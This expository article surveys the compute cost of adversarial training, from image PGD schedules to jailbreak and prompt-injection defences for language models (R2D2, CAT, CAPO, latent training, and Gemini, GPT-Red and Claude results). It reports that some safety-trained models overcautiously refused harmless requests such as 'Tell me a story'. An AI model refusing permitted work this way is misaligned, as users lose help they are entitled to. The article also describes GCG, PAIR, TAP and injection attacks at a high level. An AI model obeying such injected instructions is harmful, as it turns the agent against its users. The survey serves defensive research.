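A fixed schedule increases the attack whether or not the network needs it. DEAT, Wang and colleagues' version of free training, adds replays during the run. One variant adds a replay every three epochs, another whenever training accuracy exceeds 40%, and the third when the sum of the pixel gradients grows. Wang and colleagues had to lower the accuracy threshold to 20% for CIFAR-100.

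With cyclic learning rates and half precision, a PreAct ResNet-18 gave these results on CIFAR-10:

| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust, 100-step PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free, m = 4 | 78.5% | 44.0% | 7.8 |
| Free, m = 8 | 74.6% | 44.1% | 15.7 |
| PGD-7 | 70.9% | 43.2% | 15.1 |
| DEAT, every three epochs | 80.1% | 42.9% | 5.8 |
| DEAT, by gradient | 79.9% | 43.4% | 6.0 |
| Single step, random start | 78.5% | 43.9% | 5.6 |

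DEAT was faster than free training, but single-step training with a random start was slightly faster still and half a point more robust. On a longer 50-epoch schedule, DEAT reached 47.8% robust accuracy against the single-step method's 45.8%, but took 2.5 times as long. A single-step run of equal length might have closed part of that gap.

The gradient rule also works for the number of steps in PGD training. Starting from one step, it cut the time for standard PGD training from 159 minutes to 144, a 9% saving that is much smaller than Amata's. It cut the time for TRADES from 456 minutes to 336. Robust accuracy changed by at most 0.3 points in both cases. With MART, a loss that gives more weight to misclassified images, the rule cut the time by almost two thirds but lowered robust accuracy from 54.2% to 49.0%.

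Friendly adversarial training instead varies the attack from image to image, stopping soon after the network misclassifies the image. In the tests by Wang's group, it halved TRADES's training time and lowered robust accuracy by about one point. According to *Adversarial Training in Low-Label Regimes with Margin-Based Interpolation* (2024), methods of this kind may produce examples that suit PGD but are too weak to give robustness against AutoAttack.

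### Newer schedules

A schedule can also vary the accuracy of each step's computation. Hou, Gao and Liu (2025) noticed in *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* that a network's activations change very little after the first few attack steps. In their Spiking-PGD method, a layer reuses its previous output if its input has changed by less than a threshold. The threshold starts at 10% and shrinks to zero over 200 epochs, so the attack is exact by the end.

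With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the method nearly matched PGD training while reportedly using less than 30% of the computation. Robust accuracy dropped sharply between epochs 25 and 50, when the layers reused many outputs, and recovered as the threshold shrank. This supports the idea that a stronger attack later in training can repair the effects of a weak one earlier.

The real saving is probably smaller. Even when a layer reuses its output, the backward pass must still multiply by that layer's weights for the gradient to reach the pixels. If only the forward passes drop to 30% of their usual compute, ten attack steps take 13F instead of 20F, and the whole batch takes 16F instead of 23F, a saving of about 30% rather than 70%.

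Other schedules change the perturbation bound ε instead of the number of steps. This saves no compute per epoch, but it can make training succeed where it would otherwise fail. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025) raises ε gradually while fine-tuning networks pretrained without adversarial training on new tasks. For a Swin transformer fine-tuned to recognise aircraft models at ε = 4/255, replacing a fixed bound with the schedule raised clean accuracy from 7.7% to 73.8% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 3.3% to 31.4%. On car models, the fixed bound already reached 29.9% under AutoAttack, and the schedule raised this to 42.0%.

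## The cost of adversarial training for the largest language models

A language model learns to predict text in a long first stage called pre-training. Adversarial training after that stage can add less than 1% to the model's training compute. Running the same attack on all the pre-training text would multiply the compute by almost eight, and searching for real attack prompts could multiply it by several hundred. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have described adversarially training their leading models after pre-training, but their announcements don't include the number of operations or GPU-hours used.

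### Why text is harder to attack than images

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter, but can only replace a token with another token. With a vocabulary of 32,000, there are about 10⁴⁵ ways to fill ten positions. The gradient shows how the loss would change if a token's embedding moved a little, but a small move in that direction usually doesn't reach another token's embedding. The attacker therefore has to shortlist replacements and run the model on each one.

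An attack on a language model also usually has to produce a particular kind of output, whereas an attack on an image classifier succeeds with any wrong label. A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a model answer a request it should refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in something an AI agent reads while it works, such as an email or a web page, to make the agent serve the attacker. Training against jailbreaks usually pairs each harmful request with a safe answer and an unsafe one. The attack makes the unsafe answer more likely, and the weight update then makes it less likely.

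A program can avoid searching for text by adding a small vector to each token's embedding, or to the activations of a hidden layer, and using PGD to find the most harmful vector. The altered input no longer corresponds to any text, so robustness to these changes is useful only if it carries over to real prompts.

### Passes per attack

Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a widely used prompt search, takes one backward pass per step to shortlist replacements and then one forward pass for each candidate it tests. R2D2, a training method from 2024, runs five GCG steps per prompt. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) count 2,565 forward and 5 backward passes for these five steps, or 2,570 in total. A ten-step attack on the embeddings takes 20 passes, about 128 times fewer.

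*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) gives the same reason for attacking embeddings: strong jailbreak prompts take a lot of computation to find, while PGD finds embedding perturbations quickly. Prompt search is easier to speed up with extra processors, though, because the candidates within a step are independent and can be tested at the same time, whereas PGD steps must run in order.

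A latent attack, which perturbs a hidden layer, can skip the layers before that one, as in image models. This saves little computation if the attacked layer is near the input.

Developers also use a second language model to write the attacks. This needs no gradients, but the attacker has to generate every attempt token by token, and the target has to respond. If the target is an agent, one attempt can involve many actions. The compute depends on how long the attempts are and how many of them fail, so it can't be measured by a simple count of passes.

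### An estimate for a large model

Ordinary training takes about 6ND operations for a model with N weights and D tokens of text. As with images, an attack step skips the weight gradients, so it takes two thirds as much, or 4ND. Ten steps on all the text, followed by a normal update on the result, take

$$\frac{10\times 4ND+6ND}{6ND}=\frac{46}{6}\approx 7.7$$

times the compute of ordinary training, the same multiple as for ten-step PGD on images.

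If the attack covers only 0.1% as many tokens, in a separate run after pre-training, the extra compute is 46N × 0.001D. This is 0.77% of the original 6ND. The table repeats the calculation for a single embedding step and for R2D2's five search steps, assuming that training uses each attacked prompt only once:

| Attack | Operations per token, with update | All pre-training tokens | Extra compute for 0.1% afterwards |
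|---|---|---|---|
| One embedding step | 10N | 1.7 times | 0.17% |
| Ten embedding steps | 46N | 7.7 times | 0.77% |
| Five prompt-search steps | 5,146N | 858 times | 86% |

For example, ordinary training of a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens needs 6 × 10²⁴ operations, or about 4.2 million GPU-hours if each GPU performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Ten embedding steps on all the text would raise this to 32 million GPU-hours. On 0.1% of the tokens, the embedding steps would add about 32,000 GPU-hours, and prompt search would add 3.6 million.

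These figures rest on several simplifications. The formula omits the arithmetic for comparing tokens with each other, which makes up a larger share of the total in long documents. Training on a clean copy of the text as well would raise the multiple from 7.7 to 8.7. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model to favor responses that score well, takes more compute per token because the model has to generate the responses first.

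The benefit of attacking all the pre-training text is also unclear. Most of that text contains no request that the model should refuse or instruction that it should ignore, so the model might become robust to changes that no attacker cares about.

### R2D2 and prompt search during training

*HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences for language models, introduced an adversarial training method called R2D2. A full GCG attack on a model with 7 billion weights took 20 minutes on one A100 processor, far too long to repeat at every update. R2D2 reduces the search for attack prompts by keeping them between updates, an idea taken from fast adversarial training on images.

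R2D2 maintains a pool of 180 prompts. For each update, it draws eight of them, improves each with five GCG steps against the current weights, and trains the model to refuse. At this rate, it draws each place in the pool about 22 times in 500 updates. Every 50 updates, it resets a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied. The loss also includes ordinary conversations to keep the model useful.

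Fine-tuning Mistral 7B this way took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours. GCG succeeded against the resulting model 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat, which had ordinary safety training. The improvement was smaller against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR and TAP, in which another language model rewrites the prompt.

R2D2's model scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and general knowledge, while an ordinary chat version of Mistral scored 6.5. Xhonneux and colleagues found a much larger loss of usefulness when they tested the model on 40 harmless requests phrased like the harmful training examples. It often refused them, even "Tell me a story". Standard benchmarks can miss this problem because the model refused mainly when the prompt included the formatting that marks a conversation, which many benchmarks omit.

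### Attacks on embeddings

Xhonneux and colleagues replaced the prompt search with ten PGD steps on the embeddings. They developed two versions. CAT trains on attacked harmful requests and ordinary conversations. CAPO needs no ordinary conversations because its loss compares the model's answers with the original model's, which discourages large changes.

R2D2 reportedly takes 299 times as much compute as CAPO over a whole run, based on reported totals of 165.6 million passes for R2D2 and 553,000 for CAPO. The reported total for CAT is 234,000 passes, but 780 updates on 64 examples, with 20 attack passes per example, come to about a million, which would make R2D2's total about 166 times CAT's.

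The ratio is also in the hundreds when computed from measured times. One update took 3.2 seconds on an A100, so a CAPO run needs about 19 minutes and a CAT run about 42. The original R2D2 run took 128 GPU-hours, about 400 times as long as CAPO and 185 times as long as CAT. Part of this difference comes from the weight updates, since CAT and CAPO train only low-rank adapters on a model compressed to 4 bits per weight.

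Training with the attack that needs less compute also made models more robust in several tests. PAIR succeeded in 40% of cases against R2D2's model and in 10% against a CAT model from the same family. A version of Phi-3-mini trained with CAPO resisted the GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN attacks every time, although the test had only 40 harmful requests. The same procedure without attacks gave no robustness, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the improvement. However, PAIR still often succeeded against two CAT models.

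This transfer to real prompts was found empirically and doesn't follow from the bound. Xhonneux and colleagues let each embedding move by 5% to 10% of the average embedding length, which is usually too little to reach another token's embedding. They report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG. The p-value of 0.0075 implies that the correlation is based on only four models.

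Training with a single attack step made models comparably robust to training with ten steps, but slightly less useful. By the estimate above, this would cut the compute per attacked token from 46N to 10N. Xhonneux and colleagues tested models with 2 to 7 billion weights and say they lacked the compute for models with 70 billion or more.

The training data can also lead a model to refuse requests because of their wording rather than their content. Both the model trained with R2D2 and the new ones often refused commands phrased like the training examples but answered the same requests, including harmful ones, when they were worded more politely. More attack steps wouldn't fix this, because the attacks start from the same narrow set of requests.

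### Latent attacks and smaller surrogates

Latent adversarial training applies the same idea to a hidden layer. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) splits the model into a part that turns text into activations and a part that turns those activations into predictions. PGD finds a perturbation of the activations, within a limit on its Euclidean size, that pushes the model towards a specific harmful answer. The weight update then trains the model to give the harmless answer despite the perturbation.

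In July 2026 Weiyi He and colleagues proposed a way to make this cheaper in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*. Their method has two parts:

- The attack runs on a surrogate, a copy of the model without the 25% of neurons that matter least to the loss. To rank the neurons, the program multiplies each neuron's activation by the gradient of the loss with respect to it. The full model then trains on the perturbation found with the surrogate.
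- The defence freezes the model and trains a small correction to the activations of one layer, with 0.0118% as many weights as the model on average.

They tested it on classifiers built from three language models. The table shows results for judging whether film reviews are positive, with compute in units of 10¹² operations per 512 tokens. The "GCG" columns give that attack's success rate. The first row was calculated from the 6ND formula.

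| Training | Llama 8B, compute | GCG | Qwen 3B, compute | GCG | Pythia 1.4B, compute | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23 | 97% | 9.5 | 99% | 4.0 | 97% |
| R2D2 | 3,750 | 58% | 331 | 35% | 162 | 19% |
| Embedding attack (CAT) | 185 | 8% | 76 | 35% | 32 | 19% |
| Latent attack | 167 | 2% | 66 | 10% | 29 | 14% |
| Surrogate and small correction | 140 | 15% | 39 | 26% | 20 | 33% |

The new method used 16%, 41% and 32% less compute than latent training on the three models, for a published average of 29.6%. It still used four to six times as much compute as ordinary training. But GCG's success rate rose by 13 to 19 percentage points compared with latent training, and on Qwen, the success rate of a simple attack with random tokens rose from 6% to 38%.

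The memory savings were larger. On Qwen, peak memory fell from 56 gigabytes to 15, which could matter more than the savings in computation to someone with a single processor.

Pruning works only up to a point. Removing a quarter of the neurons from the Pythia surrogate raised GCG's success rate from 26% to 33%, but removing half raised it to 89%. Removing a random quarter instead raised it to 95%.

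Latent training took less compute than the embedding attack mainly because it used eight attack steps instead of ten. It attacked layers close to the input, so skipping the earlier layers saved little. By Weiyi He and colleagues' formulas, latent training on Llama would take slightly more compute than CAT with the same number of steps, partly because it updates all the weights.

Despite its high compute, R2D2 was the most robust method on only one task, checking whether two short strings match. In this task, the attacker's ten added tokens made up a large part of the input. GCG succeeded in 4% of cases against R2D2, 52% against the surrogate method and 88% against latent training. The tests used only ten GCG steps on 100 examples, so stronger attacks might change all these figures.

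### How the costs of attack and defence grow

Without safety training, larger language models are not reliably harder to attack. Howe and colleagues found this with text classifiers, and *HarmBench* found no link between size and robustness within model families from 7 to 70 billion weights. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which measures robustness by the compute an attacker needs, reports that the benefits of size depend on the type of attack.

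More attack compute does raise the success rate smoothly. Howe and colleagues describe the relationship as

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}=10^{b}\,\kappa^{a}$$

where ρ is the success rate, κ is the attack's compute and a and b are fitted constants. When success is rare, it grows roughly as a power of the compute.

A small amount of adversarial training greatly increases the compute an attack needs. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 new examples with GCG and trained on a mixture of clean and attacked ones. On several tasks, five rounds lowered the attack's success rate from over 90% to under 20%. In spam detection, an attack using 0.0001% of the model's pre-training compute on each email succeeded half the time before adversarial training. After adversarial training with 0.001% of the pre-training compute, it succeeded less than 10% of the time.

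They then measured how much compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate as the defender trains for longer. For every model size, the compute the attacker needed grew more slowly than the defender's, so if both sides double their compute, the attack succeeds more often. Larger models shifted the balance in the defender's favour. If this trend continues, defence could eventually require less compute than attack, but that extrapolates beyond 12 billion weights.

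Growth rates alone can make the defender's position look worse than it is. The defender adversarially trains each model once, while the attacker in these experiments has to run GCG again for each email. In the spam example, attacking one email took a tenth as much compute as the whole adversarial training run. Attackers who can reuse a prompt avoid this repeated computation. Google DeepMind spent less than $10 to create a prompt injection that worked on most test conversations with an undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash.

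### What developers report

Google DeepMind describes how it trained Gemini 2.5 in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). The team generated varied conversations in which Gemini uses tools such as email, then used automated attacks to insert thousands of successful injections. To get safe responses, the team had a version of Gemini with a warning added to its prompt write them, then filtered out any that still followed the injection. It trained Gemini 2.5 on the resulting data with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

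The table gives the success rates of three attacks that adapt to the model under test. TAP and actor-critic produce natural language, while beam search produces unusual strings of tokens. The adversarial training data did not include the calendar tool.

| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
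| Actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average reduction of about 47% that Google DeepMind reports is in percentage points, from 89% to 42%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training, because Gemini 2.5 is also more capable than 2.0, and the team found that better instruction-following can make a model easier to attack. They saw no loss of general performance.

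Adding the warning to the prompt takes much less computation than adversarial training, and it reduced attack success more in the worst case. It lowered TAP's success rate on the calendar from 94.6% to 6.2% for Gemini 2.5, and had already lowered the rate to 10.8% for Gemini 2.0. However, because the warning tells the model not to reveal private information, it could also block sharing that the user wants.

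OpenAI trains a language model to attack the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas. According to *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), the attacker tests each prompt injection on a simulated agent, reads the agent's reasoning and revises the attack. OpenAI then trains the agent mainly on the attacks that currently succeed.

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a larger version of this approach. GPT-Red and a group of defender models train together. The attacker is rewarded for successful injections, and the defenders are rewarded for resisting them and finishing their original task. OpenAI then used GPT-Red to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6. It reports that GPT-5.6 had one-sixth as many failures on its hardest test of direct injections as the company's best model from four months earlier, with no loss of capability. GPT-5.6 failed on only 0.05% of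 GPT-Red's own direct injections, but it had been trained against GPT-Red's attacks.

OpenAI compares the compute used for GPT-Red to that of some of its largest post-training runs but gives no absolute figure. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace and colleagues (2026) call it the largest safety training run for a language model ever documented. Most published estimates of the compute used in adversarial training would miss this, because they count the attack steps within the defender's training but not the training of the attacker. A trained attacker can also be reused for several later models, which spreads the compute used to train it across them.

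Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, with reinforcement learning on prompt injections in simulated web pages. An attacker with 100 attempts per scenario succeeded in 8.0% of attacks on the model alone, compared with 13.8% for the earlier Sonnet 4.5. Adding improved safeguards, including separate classifiers that scan incoming text, lowered the rate for Opus 4.5 to 1.4%. Anthropic does not report how much compute the training or the classifiers used.

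Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about how well automated attackers replace people. Anthropic wrote that human experts consistently find more creative attacks than automated systems. In OpenAI's later test against GPT-5.1, the automated attacker GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and people in 13%. The test measured success in given scenarios, which is not quite the same as creativity.

### Affordable training and its coverage

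Weiyi He and colleagues call scaling adversarial training to modern language models "computationally infeasible". The estimate supports this for prompt search, which would take nearly as much compute as pre-training even if it were applied to only 0.1% of the tokens. Ten embedding steps on all the text would also be hard to justify, since the developer could use the same compute to pre-train a much more capable model. But a short run of adversarial training after pre-training is clearly feasible, and the leading developers already do it.

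The protection a model gains from adversarial training depends on the attacks used in training. In Howe and colleagues' experiments, training on GCG strings at the end of the text also protected against a weaker attack in the same place. Larger models kept much of their robustness when the string was placed slightly earlier, but no model reliably resisted it at the beginning of the text. Training on random strings gave the larger models little protection against GCG.

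Using a fixed set of attack prompts avoids having to search for attacks during training, but it can make a model seem safer than it is. Google DeepMind kept 1,799 prompts containing injections that had worked well on Gemini 2.0. Their success rate fell from 92% to 18% on Gemini 2.5, but new attacks built against Gemini 2.5 succeeded up to 94.6% of the time. The team writes that adversarial training protects against known attacks and that its effect on unknown ones is "unquantifiable".

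A larger collection of attacks doesn't necessarily cover more kinds of attack. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, warns that a large collection may consist of one attack repeated, and reports a case in which training on more injections made agents easier to hijack.

OpenAI addresses this problem by training an attacker alongside its targets, because the attacker then gets no reward for attacks that have stopped working. An early version of GPT-Red found a new class of injections that imitate the model's own reasoning, and these succeeded over 95% of the time against GPT-5.1. After further training, the rate for GPT-5.6 was below 10%, which is still high for a class of attack that OpenAI knew about and trained against.
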